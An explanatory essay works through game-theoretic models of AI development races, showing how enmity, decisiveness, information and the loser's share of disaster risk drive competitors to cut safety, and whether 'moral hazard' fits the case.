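# Moral hazard in AI races: when the loser causes or suffers more of the disaster

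## The race model: safety traded for speed

In an AI race, firms or states compete to be the first to build a powerful form of AI. The winner may gain a lasting commercial or military lead, so every competitor has a reason to hurry. Precautions take time, and a laboratory that spends six months testing a system before releasing it gives its rivals six more months to work on theirs. But a bad enough failure would also harm competitors who had been careful and people who had never entered the race.

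Developers of other dangerous technologies have faced the same choice. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the government to delay while the team did more calculations and tests. The work went ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes this partly to the government's uncertainty about Germany's progress towards its own bomb.

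Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, is one way to study AI races. The danger of a race depends partly on whose carelessness can cause the disaster. This is easy to confuse with the separate question of whom the disaster hurts. Studying either question requires a model in which competitors choose how careful to be.

### Only the winner's safety counts

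The starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a number measuring how able it is before it takes any precautions, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins, however small the margin. A team with capability 0.9 and safety level 0.7 scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety level 0.3, which scores 0.3.

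The winner then switches its AI on. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level; otherwise there is a disaster. In the example the weaker team has won, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. The stronger team's precautions don't affect this chance, because that team never finished its AI. Armstrong and colleagues leave the losers out because a careless team that set off a disaster before anyone else had built an AI would have been the first to build one, and so would be the winner.

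Each team's capability is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum μ equally likely. A team can gain at most one point by giving up safety, so a larger μ represents a technology for which the race depends more on skill and less on willingness to sacrifice safety. If μ is 10, the gap between two teams will usually be too large to close by giving up safety. If μ is 0.1, a team can overturn any rival's lead by giving up a tenth of its safety.

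A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. Enmity measures how much a team loses when someone else succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of a team with an enmity of 0.4, which finds a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but do not consider them further.

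### Two competitors and some luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this and cut the field to two competitors, which they describe as states racing for a military technology. They write x for capability, s for the safety level, η (eta) for enmity and k for what Armstrong's teams called the score. They call k performance:

k = x − s

Their main change concerns how performance decides the winner. In the older model a lead of one part in a million wins for certain, and research rarely goes like that. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recall that Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor, although Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race, had already discovered that graphite would serve and had failed to apply it. So they let a lead in performance improve a competitor's odds without settling the matter. The chance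 that competitor 1 wins is

P₁ = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

and competitor 2 wins with the remaining probability. This is a logistic formula, and only the difference between the two performances affects the result. The new quantity m is decisiveness, or how surely a lead wins the race. Take a lead of 0.1. When m is 0 the lead is useless and each side wins half the time. At m = 5 the leader wins about 62 per cent of the time, at m = 10 about 73 per cent, and at m = 50 more than 99 per cent. As m grows without limit the formula turns back into the rule that the better performer always wins, which makes the older model a special case of the newer one.

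Decisiveness is hard to measure, but *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, connects it with the number of routes that researchers still have to search. When nobody knows which algorithms lead to advanced AI, m is low because a laggard may stumble on the right one. It is high when progress comes from running known algorithms on more computing power, since the competitor with more computing power will probably reach advanced AI first.

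Each competitor tries to make its expected payoff as large as possible. For competitor 1 this is

u₁ = s₁·P₁ + (1 − η)·s₂·P₂

The first part is the chance that competitor 1 wins and its technology works, multiplied by a payoff of 1. The second is the chance that the rival wins and the rival's technology works, multiplied by 1 − η. A disaster pays 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. Raising competitor 1's safety level makes its victory more likely to be safe, but also lowers k₁ and therefore its chance of winning.

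Enmity (η) depends partly on how much the rivals hate each other and partly on the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that the United States would have run smaller risks if its rival for the bomb had been Britain rather than Germany. But two bitter enemies racing to design a slightly better fighter jet have a low η, because the loser gives up very little.

Two assumptions in this base model matter for what follows. First, a disaster harms both competitors equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that igniting the atmosphere would certainly do so, but the disaster need not kill everyone. Bova and colleagues point out that equal payoffs of 0 would also fit an accident that led governments to ban the technology altogether, so that nobody benefited from it. Second, only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster, an assumption taken from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Later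 in their article, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop this second assumption and give the winner's safety level a weight of γ and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ.

The model also leaves out time, since each competitor picks a safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead study two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance, while the level of capability that is safe to reach rises at a fixed rate. A single choice is still enough to show why competitors are tempted to cut safety.

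### Why cutting safety pays

Game theorists predict behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each competitor, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which John Nash shared, Mäler gave trade wars and excessive pollution as cases in which each party acts rationally but the group as a whole does not.

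A race can be another such case. Suppose that two competitors have equal capabilities and know it, that enmity is 0.9 and that decisiveness is 10. Suppose also that each has only two options: complete safety, or a cut to 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. If one cuts and the other does not, the one that cuts leads by 0.15 in performance and wins about 82 per cent of the time. The payoff formula then gives these results, with competitor 1's payoff first in each cell:

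| | Competitor 2 keeps safety at 1 | Competitor 2 cuts to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitor 1 keeps safety at 1** | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.25, 0.71 |
| **Competitor 1 cuts to 0.85** | 0.71, 0.25 | 0.47, 0.47 |

If competitor 2 is careful, competitor 1 does better by cutting safety (an expected payoff of 0.71 against 0.55). If competitor 2 cuts safety, competitor 1 still does better by cutting it too (0.47 against 0.25). Competitor 2 faces the same payoffs, so both cut safety. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both were careful, but the cuts add a 15 per cent risk of disaster and lower each competitor's expected payoff from 0.55 to 0.47.

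With only two options, the damage stops there, but it goes much further if the competitors can choose any safety level. If both start at complete safety and one lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 2.5 percentage points. Winning in place of a safe rival is worth 0.9 to it, so its expected gain is about 0.0225. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its technology now fails one time in a hundred, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is more than four times the loss. The rival responds with the same cut, which makes the two level again, and the same calculation then applies at a slightly lower safety level.

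As safety falls, competitors gain less from each further reduction, because winning is worth less when the winner's technology is likely to fail. At a shared safety level s, the gain from the next small reduction is 0.0225 times s, while the loss stays at 0.005. The two are equal at a safety level of about 0.22, which is the equilibrium. By then the chance of disaster has reached 78 per cent, and each competitor's expected payoff has fallen from 0.55 to 0.12. Armstrong and colleagues, who weigh the same gain and loss in their own model, compare the process to a ratchet, with each team reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others until no further reduction is worth making.

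Rivalry alone does not lead competitors to cut safety. If decisiveness falls from 10 to 2 and everything else stays the same, the first 0.01 cut in safety raises the chance of winning by only half a percentage point. A competitor that made this cut would gain 0.0045 and lose 0.005, so both stay at complete safety, although they dislike each other as much as before. Emery-Xu and colleagues offered this result to explain why leading AI laboratories were still investing significantly in safety in 2022, even though they published their results and knew roughly where they stood. The older model did not predict that investment.

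The result also depends on how bad a disaster is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that losing control of a superintelligent AI could be far worse than a safe win is good. They model two states that either declare a moratorium (a safety level of 1) or race at a safety level of 0.85, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and they subtract a penalty C if disaster occurs. With the table's numbers in their formulas, restraint becomes the better reply to a restrained rival once C exceeds about 1.3, where a safe win is worth 1. Restraint is the better reply to a racing rival only when C exceeds about 7.9. Between those two figures, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

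With this cost, the game is mathematically the same as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's on a different scale, although Roussel and colleagues present the cost as a departure from it. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C returns a disaster to 0 and a safe win to 1. The only difference is that enmity is divided by 1 + C. When C is 1.3, an enmity of 0.9 shrinks to about 0.39. A competitor that dreads disaster will therefore behave like one that rather likes its rival, and a low η can describe either.

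### What the competitors know

The worked case assumed that both sides knew they were equally capable. Real competitors may know much less, and both of the original models compare three information regimes. In all three, the competitors know μ, the enmity, and how the race works. The regimes differ in what the competitors know about capabilities.

With no information, a competitor does not know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what money and talent they had but had little idea how hard the problem was. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the no-information case as the least a competitor could know, since real competitors have at least some idea how to build the technology. A competitor with no information can base its choice only on the general features of the race, so its strategy is a single safety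 level.

With private information, each competitor knows its own capability but not its rival's. The Soviet biological weapons programme, hidden in closed cities, came close to this. A strategy is now a rule that gives a safety level for every capability the competitor might have. The equilibrium is Bayesian, a concept based on work John Harsanyi published in the late 1960s. Each competitor works out how likely each possible rival capability is and picks the safety level that does best on average. If μ is 1 and its own capability is 0.8, for example, it calculates an 80 per cent chance that its rival is less capable. The two rules form a Bayesian equilibrium when neither competitor, whatever its capability, would gain by changing its rule while the other kept to theirs.

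With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, perhaps because spying exposes secrets or because the competitors demonstrate what they can do, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953. Each competitor can then choose its safety level based on the exact gap in capability. Unless decisiveness is infinite, luck still affects who wins in all three regimes, so even competitors who know the gap can't be sure who will win.

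Emery-Xu and colleagues find that in all of these regimes the race becomes more dangerous as more of the disaster risk depends on the loser's safety level. Emery and colleagues had called the cause moral hazard, meaning that each competitor chooses less safety when part of the benefit comes only if its rival wins.

The article's abstract states this finding in terms of the loser's "impact on safety", meaning the effect of the loser's precautions on the chance of a disaster. The phrase is easy to misread as the effect of a disaster on the loser, which in this model is the same as its effect on the winner, since both get 0.

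## What moral hazard means, and whether the term fits a race

The term "moral hazard" comes from nineteenth-century fire insurance. According to *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996), insurers used it to mean a mixture of bad character and temptation, which they thought they had a duty to keep out of their business. They called some people moral hazards and refused to insure them. Economists now use the term for the way insurance against a loss weakens the reasons to prevent it, which requires no bad character.

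Kenneth Arrow brought the term "moral hazard" into economics in 1963, in an article about why markets left so many medical costs uninsured. Pauly (1968), in *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, replied that complete insurance might not be desirable. A patient whose policy covers everything uses medical care as though it were free. Patients may know that premiums rise if everyone does this, but one who holds back gains almost nothing, because the other policyholders pay nearly all of the cost. Pauly recognised this as a prisoners' dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone showed restraint, but nobody has a reason to. He considered the patient's behaviour rational, not a sign of "moral perfidy". PennLDI's short history of the exchange, also titled *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, quotes that phrase and Arrow's reply, which conceded the point.

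Patients spend after they fall ill, whereas in a race the carelessness comes before the loss. Insurance can also lead to carelessness before a loss. Parra and Winter (2023) explain in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* that policyholders pay the whole cost of their precautions but get only some of the benefit. Suppose a $500 inspection lowers the chance of a $200,000 fire by one percentage point. It saves $2,000 on average, so an uninsured owner pays for it. A fully insured owner gains nothing from the inspection and doesn't pay for it. If the policy leaves the owner with 30 per cent of any loss, the inspection saves the owner $600 on average, which is enough to justify paying for it. This is why insurers leave part of the risk with the policyholder.

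An insurer could also require the inspection in the contract. Some policies specify the number of fire extinguishers, but no motor policy can specify how closely a driver must watch the road. Parra and Winter point out that moral hazard would not be an issue if contracts could cover every precaution.

### Hidden effort and shared results

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, wrote more generally that the problem may arise whenever people share a risk and their private actions change the odds, as in insurance, employment and delegated decisions. Economists call this hidden action and distinguish it from hidden information, where one party already knows something relevant when the two sign a contract, as when someone buys health insurance knowing they are sick. In a race, a competitor's capability is information, so the information regimes of the race models concern hidden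 information. Any moral hazard has to lie in the choice of safety level, which is an action.

Three years later, in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied people who produce something together. Suppose two partners split their profits equally, and an extra hour's work by either adds $30 to the profits but takes effort that partner values at $20. The hour is worth more than the effort, but whoever works it receives only $15, so neither partner works it. With a 70:30 split, the first partner would receive $21 for an extra hour and the second only $9, so only the first would work it.

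*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out Holmstrom's proof that no rule for sharing out the whole of a joint result can get the best level of effort from every member. Each partner would have to receive the full value of every extra dollar they produce, which is impossible if they share that dollar. More complicated rules also fail. Because nobody can tell who slacked, they would have to penalize every member for a shortfall by at least as much as that member could have saved by causing it, and those penalties would add up to more than the shortfall.

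The team can avoid this problem with a contract that pays each member a fixed amount if total output reaches a target and nothing otherwise. Someone outside the team must be willing to enforce the contract and keep what the members forfeit. Even then, Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that such a contract does not generally produce the best effort from members who dislike risk.

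### Four premises, tried on a race

All these cases rest on four premises: someone chooses a level of precaution or effort, that person bears the burden of it, others get part of the benefit, and no contract can bind that person to a particular level.

A race meets the first condition, since each competitor picks a safety level. It meets the second more harshly than insurance does. The owner who pays for an inspection loses $500 and nothing else, while a competitor that takes more care lowers its own chance of winning and raises its rival's by the same amount.

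The third premise depends on whose safety level counts. If only the winner's does, a competitor's precautions matter only when it wins, and they protect its own prize. The rival also benefits a little, unless enmity is 1, because it would rather lose than suffer a disaster. When the loser's safety level also counts, far more of the benefit goes to the rival. Some of a competitor's precautions then help only when it loses, by making the rival's victory safer. With an enmity of 0.9, the competitor values that victory at a tenth of its own, but it bears the full reduction in its chance of winning that the precautions cause.

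At an enmity of 0, nothing would discourage the competitor from protecting its rival's victory. Parra and Winter make a similar point about marriage. One spouse's shirking imposes costs on the other, but they write that "love solves the moral hazard problem" in an ideal marriage, because each spouse feels the other's costs as their own.

It is less clear whether a race meets the fourth premise. No court could hold rival states to a safety level, so no contract fixes their choice. In insurance, however, a contract exists but leaves the choice open. Parra and Winter treat the existence of a contract as the difference between moral hazard and externalities in general, meaning effects that a decision has on other people. An insurer has a contract with its policyholder, while a factory that pollutes a river generally has none with the city downstream. By that standard, two racing states resemble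 the factory and the city, and "moral hazard" is the wrong term.

Parra and Winter call this limit tenuous. Anyone who follows Thomas Hobbes in treating law and social norms as a contract among all members of a society can count every externality as moral hazard. In this looser sense, the term would fit two companies racing under the same laws, but probably not two states, since Hobbes thought that sovereigns had no such contract with one another. But if two states signed a treaty to test every system before release, and neither could check how thoroughly the other had tested, careless testing would be moral hazard even in the strict sense.

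### A team, or a policyholder?

Moral hazard in teams is the version in the economic literature closest to a race in which both competitors' safety levels count. Their joint product is the chance of avoiding a disaster. Each competitor bears the burden of its own contribution but shares the result with the other, and no outsider adjusts their rewards to make care worthwhile.

The fit is imperfect, because partners in a firm are not also competing with each other for a prize. Secrecy is also less of a problem in a race. If the partners could see each other's hours, they could pay for them and the problem would go away. In the race model, when capabilities are public, each competitor can work out exactly which safety level its rival will choose, but nobody pays either of them to take precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that even then, the danger grows with the loser's share of the risk.

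A disaster is rather like the team's penalty for missing its target, since it takes everything from everyone, but it may not deter competitors as well. The penalty works because even the slightest shortfall is certain to trigger it. A slight cut in safety makes a disaster only slightly more likely, and a competitor may accept that risk for a better chance of winning.

Moral hazard in the insurance sense requires a careless party that escapes some of the loss it causes. No competitor does so in the base model, because nobody compensates the winner for a disaster. The winner is like an uninsured owner who skips the inspection to get to market first.

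The term fits better if something shields the winner from the harm it causes. Limited liability does this by ensuring that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets wins the race and then causes $100 billion of damage. It can pay for only a tenth of the harm, and its victims bear the rest. Before the accident, it therefore has as little reason to take care as a policyholder with 90 per cent cover, although it has paid no premium and its victims never agreed to insure it.

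How much a shield of this kind matters is debatable. Baker thinks conventional economic accounts exaggerate the effect of real insurance on behaviour. One reason they might is that a fire policy replaces the house but not the people in it. Similarly, limited liability could not protect a winner from a disaster that killed everyone.

### Free riding and the change of label

A public good is something people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it, such as clean air. Free riding means contributing too little to a public good because others will share the benefit, or will provide it anyway. In the simplest case everyone's contributions count equally, but they can also be weighted differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that their rule for combining the two safety levels is the same as the "weighted sum" in research on public goods, citing a 2021 survey by Wolfgang Buchholz and Todd Sandler.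 With a winner's share of 0.7, adding 0.1 to the winner's safety level raises the chance of avoiding a disaster by 0.07, and the same addition by the loser raises it by 0.03.

They also mention Sandler's observation that, after 1985, states cut their sulphur emissions far more than their nitrogen oxide emissions. They attribute this to a state keeping much more of the benefit when it cuts sulphur. The two pollutants may also differ in how much they cost to cut, so the comparison works better as an illustration of the idea than as proof.

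Free riding can occur without a contract or hidden behaviour. A government can openly refuse to cut emissions and still enjoy the cleaner air from its neighbours' cuts. Moral hazard doesn't require a public good, since a fully insured driver who stops checking the mirrors isn't relying on anyone else to check them. The two overlap in teams, where each member's effort is hidden and everyone shares the result.

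The race belongs near that overlap, though "free riding" may wrongly suggest that a competitor relaxes because its rival is being careful. Suppose that two equally capable competitors in the model are in equilibrium with safety levels below 1. If the winner's share of the risk is more than a half and one competitor becomes slightly more careful, the other's best response is to become more careful too. The first competitor's extra care makes the second more likely to win, which gives the second more reason to make its victory safe. If the winner's share is exactly a half, a small change in one competitor's safety level gives the other no reason to change its own. Competitors in the model take less care because they keep less of the benefit of their own precautions, not because they rely on each other's.

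In June 2022, Emery and colleagues called this a "moral hazard effect", because competitors bear all the costs of their safety investments without receiving the full benefits. Parra and Winter describe a policyholder in almost exactly the same way. The 2022 paper is marked as a preliminary draft and not for citation, so the authority for the result is the article published in 2023. That article attributes the same finding to the same mechanism but calls it a "public-good effect". The newer label is more exact because it implies neither a contract nor a hidden action, but "moral hazard" is still a fair description in Holmstrom's sense of moral hazard in teams.

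Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. The third premise is missing, because the driver may do this even while bearing all the harm from a crash. Similarly, an AI laboratory with no rivals could release stronger systems sooner because it had a better method of catching dangerous behaviour. The race model excludes this response, because competitors choose the chance of success directly rather than choosing a precaution and then deciding how much risk to take with it.

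### Causing a disaster and suffering from it

Who can cause a disaster and who suffers from it can vary independently:

| | A disaster harms both equally | A disaster harms the loser more |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the winner's safety counts** | The first country to test a bomb ignites the atmosphere, as Teller feared | The winner puts an AI in charge of its missiles, and a fault sends some of them into the rival's cities |
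| **The loser's safety counts too** | Either of two rival laboratories can leak an influenza virus that spreads around the world | Either side's AI can release a destructive computer virus by accident, and the winner's better AI protects the winner's own networks |

The lower row is plausible. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the virus behind the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 probably came from a research laboratory, and a laboratory can leak a virus whether or not it is ahead of anyone. A competitor can also keep taking risks after losing a race. The United States tried and failed to launch a satellite in December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union had launched the first one.

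Some accidents harm the competitor that causes them, whether it is winning or losing. In 1979, anthrax escaped through carelessness from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people in the city (Emery-Xu and colleagues date the leak to 1982). A competitor that expects to suffer from its own accidents has an incentive to prevent them.

The moral-hazard effect appears between the upper row and the lower one. Unequal harm appears between the left column and the right, and it needs a separate analysis. The insurance version of moral hazard also belongs on the right when the winner escapes part of the loss. "Moral hazard" could therefore describe a problem in either direction, but the finding about the loser's share of the risk applies only to the left column.

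## How the loser's share of the risk lowers safety

Technology races often involve a series of tests, and a competitor can run dangerous ones without ever finishing first. Emery-Xu and colleagues give this as their reason for letting the loser's safety level affect the risk, and they cite the failed American satellite launch of 1957 as an example. If each test carries some risk, the total risk depends on how careful both sides were. Emery and colleagues make the same argument about AI because a losing team's misaligned system could still do significant harm.

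The loser's share of the risk depends on how the race ends. If several laboratories are running fairly safe systems and one discovers an algorithm that takes it straight to advanced AI, nearly all the danger comes from the winner. If progress is gradual, the losers' systems may be almost as powerful and dangerous as the winner's when the race ends.

Some recent models leave out the possibility that the loser causes a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the capability of the more advanced firm. In one pattern they describe, the follower always develops at full speed while the leader sometimes pauses. The follower's speed adds no danger until it catches up, but it would add danger sooner if the follower's own experiments could cause a disaster.

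With γ (gamma) as the winner's share of the risk, the chance of avoiding a disaster if competitor 1 wins is

ŝ₁ = γ·s₁ + (1 − γ)·s₂

and if competitor 2 wins, it is

ŝ₂ = γ·s₂ + (1 − γ)·s₁

When γ is 1, only the winner's safety level counts, as in the base model. When γ is 0.5, the winner's and loser's levels count equally. One can think of γ as the chance that the winner, rather than the loser, runs a single critical test that decides whether there is a disaster.

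Emery-Xu and colleagues consider only values between 0.5 and 1. In the 2022 draft's simulations with public capabilities, the pattern reverses below 0.5, where risk falls as the loser's share grows. Emery and colleagues set those cases aside because a competitor that never completes the technology is unlikely to add more risk than one that does.

Giving the loser some weight doesn't by itself make a race more dangerous. In the earlier example, a team with a safety level of 0.3 beat a more careful team with a level of 0.7, and the chance of disaster was 70 per cent when only the winner counted. At γ = 0.5 it would be 50 per cent if both teams kept the same safety levels, but they would change them.

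### Deriving the equilibrium

The effect is easiest to see when competitors have no information, because each then chooses a single safety level. Competitor 1's expected payoff is

u₁ = P₁·[γ·s₁ + (1 − γ)·s₂] + (1 − η)·P₂·[γ·s₂ + (1 − γ)·s₁]

where P₁ and P₂ are the chances of winning, averaged over all the capabilities the two might have. The two parts cover victory and defeat, as in the base model, but competitor 1's own safety level, s₁, now appears in both.

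Suppose competitor 1 raises s₁ slightly. If the chances of winning stayed the same, its payoff would rise, per unit of extra safety, by

γ·P₁ + (1 − η)·(1 − γ)·P₂

The extra safety makes disaster less likely if competitor 1 wins. It also reduces the risk if the rival wins, but by less, and competitor 1 values the rival's victory at only 1 − η.

But extra safety also lowers performance. Let d be the average chance of winning that a competitor gives up per unit of extra safety. Whatever chance competitor 1 loses, its rival gains, so competitor 1 exchanges a victory worth ŝ₁ for a defeat worth (1 − η)·ŝ₂. The cost per unit is therefore

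d·[ŝ₁ − (1 − η)·ŝ₂]

At the best choice, the benefit of a little more safety equals its cost. The two competitors are in the same position, so both choose the same level s in the symmetric equilibrium. Each wins half the time, and ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ both equal s. The difference in value between victory and defeat is then s − (1 − η)·s, or η·s, which gives

½·[γ + (1 − γ)·(1 − η)] = d·η·s

Solving for s gives the equilibrium safety level:

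s* = [γ + (1 − γ)·(1 − η)] / (2·η·d)

If this is more than 1, competitors choose complete safety. The formula is Proposition 6 in Emery-Xu and colleagues' article, and the proof in the 2022 draft follows the same steps.

In the article, d is [F(μ) − F(0)]/μ. F(μ) is the chance that a competitor with the highest possible capability beats a randomly drawn rival when both choose the same safety level, and F(0) is the same chance for one with the lowest possible capability. If μ is 1.44 and decisiveness is 10, these chances are about 95 and 5 per cent, so d is 0.90 divided by 1.44, or about 0.63.

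A competitor that cuts its safety level by 0.01 therefore raises its chance of winning by about 0.63 percentage points. In the earlier example with the same decisiveness, where the competitors knew they were equally capable, the same cut raised it by 2.5 points. Competitors with no information may well be far apart in capability, and then a small cut is unlikely to change who wins. This is why, when enmity is 0.9 and only the winner's safety counts, they choose a safety level of 0.89, while competitors who know they are equally capable choose 0.22.

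### How far safety falls

The top of the formula contains the whole effect of γ, and it can be written more simply:

γ + (1 − γ)·(1 − η) = 1 − η·(1 − γ)

Sharing the risk multiplies the safety level by this amount, as long as the level was below 1 to begin with. With an enmity of 0.9 and equal shares, the amount is 0.5 plus 0.05, so competitors choose 55 per cent of the safety they would have chosen if only the winner's safety had counted.

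Emery-Xu and colleagues show the size of the effect in a graph, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Putting those values into their formula gives the following chances of disaster:

| Winner's share of the risk (γ) | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck (m infinite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 51% | 56% |

The risk of disaster rises most in the least decisive race, by about 45 percentage points. When only the winner's safety counts, competitors in that race give up almost no safety, because they would gain too little by doing so. When the loser's share equals the winner's, they accept nearly as much risk as competitors in a race without luck. At m = 5, even a share of one tenth for the loser raises the risk of disaster from 1 to 10 per cent.

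All of this increase comes from changes in behaviour. Both competitors choose the same safety level, so changing the weights doesn't change their weighted average. When competitors know their own capabilities, a selection effect adds to the danger, because the loser tends to be the one that chose less safety.

### Enmity and the size of the cut

Sharing the risk reduces safety by a larger proportion between bitter enemies, because the fraction of safety lost is η·(1 − γ), which rises with enmity, η. With equal shares, competitors give up 45 per cent of their safety at an enmity of 0.9 and half at an enmity of 1.

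The absolute cut, however, does not depend on enmity, as Emery and colleagues noted in their draft. With a decisiveness of 10, safety falls by 0.40 at both levels of enmity, from 0.89 to 0.49 at the lower and from 0.80 to 0.40 at the higher.

Enmity (η) doesn't change the size of the fall in safety, because it affects both sides of the decision. A competitor that hates its rival more loses more of the benefit of its precautions when some of them protect the rival's victory. It also gains more from winning, and since winning is worth less when the technology is likely to fail, each reduction in safety does more to weaken the temptation to cut further. Both effects grow in proportion to η, so it cancels out, and the fall in safety needed to balance them is (1 − γ)/(2·d).

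This no longer holds when safety reaches its maximum of 1. With the same μ and decisiveness, competitors with an enmity of 0.6 choose complete safety if only the winner's level counts, and they would choose more if they could. With equal shares they choose 0.93, so safety falls by only 0.07. At an enmity of 0.5 they choose complete safety in both cases.

A shared risk can therefore make a race dangerous that would otherwise have been perfectly safe. In this example, that happens when enmity is between about 0.57 and 0.80. Below that range, the loser's share makes no difference, because the competitors care enough about each other's success, or gain little enough from winning, that neither wants to cut any safety.

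### Shouldn't shared responsibility make everyone more careful?

A competitor whose carelessness can cause a disaster even after it has lost appears to have an additional reason to take care. Its precautions affect the risk whoever wins, whereas in the base model they affect it only if the competitor wins.

The additional reason weakens an existing one. At γ = 1, a competitor's precautions have their full effect when it wins, which is half the time, and no effect when it loses. At γ = 0.5, they have half their effect whether it wins or loses. In both cases, an extra 0.1 of safety would reduce the chance of disaster by 0.05 on average if the odds of winning stayed the same. The competitor has no more influence over the disaster than before, but more of that influence now goes toward making a rival's victory safer, and the competitor doesn't want the rival to win.

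Both competitors end up worse off when the loser also contributes to the risk. With an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 10, each has an expected payoff of 0.49 when only the winner's safety counts and 0.27 when the shares are equal. If both chose complete safety, each would get 0.55 in either case. Emery and colleagues therefore describe the race with shared risk as closer to a traditional prisoner's dilemma.

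This answer works only because the two shares in the weighted sum add up to 1, so raising the loser's share of responsibility lowers the winner's. If either competitor could cause the whole disaster by itself, each would have full responsibility whether it won or lost, and the objection would be much stronger.

### When one careless competitor is enough

A weighted sum lets one side's care make up for the other's carelessness. If one laboratory takes every precaution and the other takes none, equal shares give a 50 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. That is hard to believe if each laboratory can release a deadly virus, because the careful one can't prevent an epidemic when the other is certain to have a leak.

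Economists who study public goods have a different rule for such cases, the weakest link, in which only the lowest contribution counts. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* cites the classic example, from a 1983 article by Jack Hirshleifer, of islanders who build dykes against flooding. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so the height of the others makes no difference. Emery and colleagues had this contrast in mind when they wrote that safety would be lower if AI safety resembled cutting carbon emissions more than building a dyke.

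The rule changes how people behave as well as how safe they are. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, compares two rules in a model where each person chooses how much effort to put into keeping a shared system running. When total effort counts, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work and everyone else does none. When the lowest effort counts, nobody can free ride this way, because doing less than the others makes the whole system less reliable. Doing more than the others would be wasted effort, so people match one another. Many levels of effort, from none up to some maximum, can be an equilibrium.

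The same thing happens if the lower of the two safety levels replaces the weighted sum in the race model. Raising safety above the rival's level lowers a competitor's chance of winning and prevents no disasters. Cutting below the rival's level improves its chance of winning, but the cut has its full effect on the chance of disaster whoever wins. In the no-information case, a shared safety level is an equilibrium as long as it is no higher than

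(2 − η) / (2·η·d)

or 1, whichever is smaller. With an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 10, this maximum is about 0.97, compared with 0.89 when only the winner's safety counts and 0.49 under a weighted sum with equal shares. So the objection is right about this kind of disaster, at least in the best equilibrium: each competitor is more careful because its carelessness can ruin everything even if it loses.

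Any lower level of safety is also an equilibrium, including none at all. A competitor that expects its rival to be careless has no reason to be careful, because its precautions would make it lose the race without preventing the disaster. Varian thinks people would probably settle on the highest level, since everyone prefers it. He finds that they certainly would if one person chose first and the others could see the choice. Rival states that hide their programmes may not be able to rely on either a shared preference or a visible first choice.

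Virus leaks do not fit the weakest-link rule perfectly, because the safer laboratory can also leak. If one laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a leak, the other has a 60 per cent chance, and the two risks are independent, the chance that neither leaks is 0.9 times 0.6, or 54 per cent. The weakest-link rule would give 60 per cent, and a weighted sum with equal shares would give 75 per cent.

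With independent risks, the symmetric equilibrium in which competitors take any precautions at all is at the same level as the weakest-link maximum. The race is still more dangerous than under the weakest-link rule, because there are two chances for something to go wrong. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the chances of disaster under the different rules are:

| What determines safety | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck (m infinite) |
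|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's safety level only | 1% | 11% | 20% |
| Weighted sum, equal shares | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Two independent risks | 0% | 5% | 23% |

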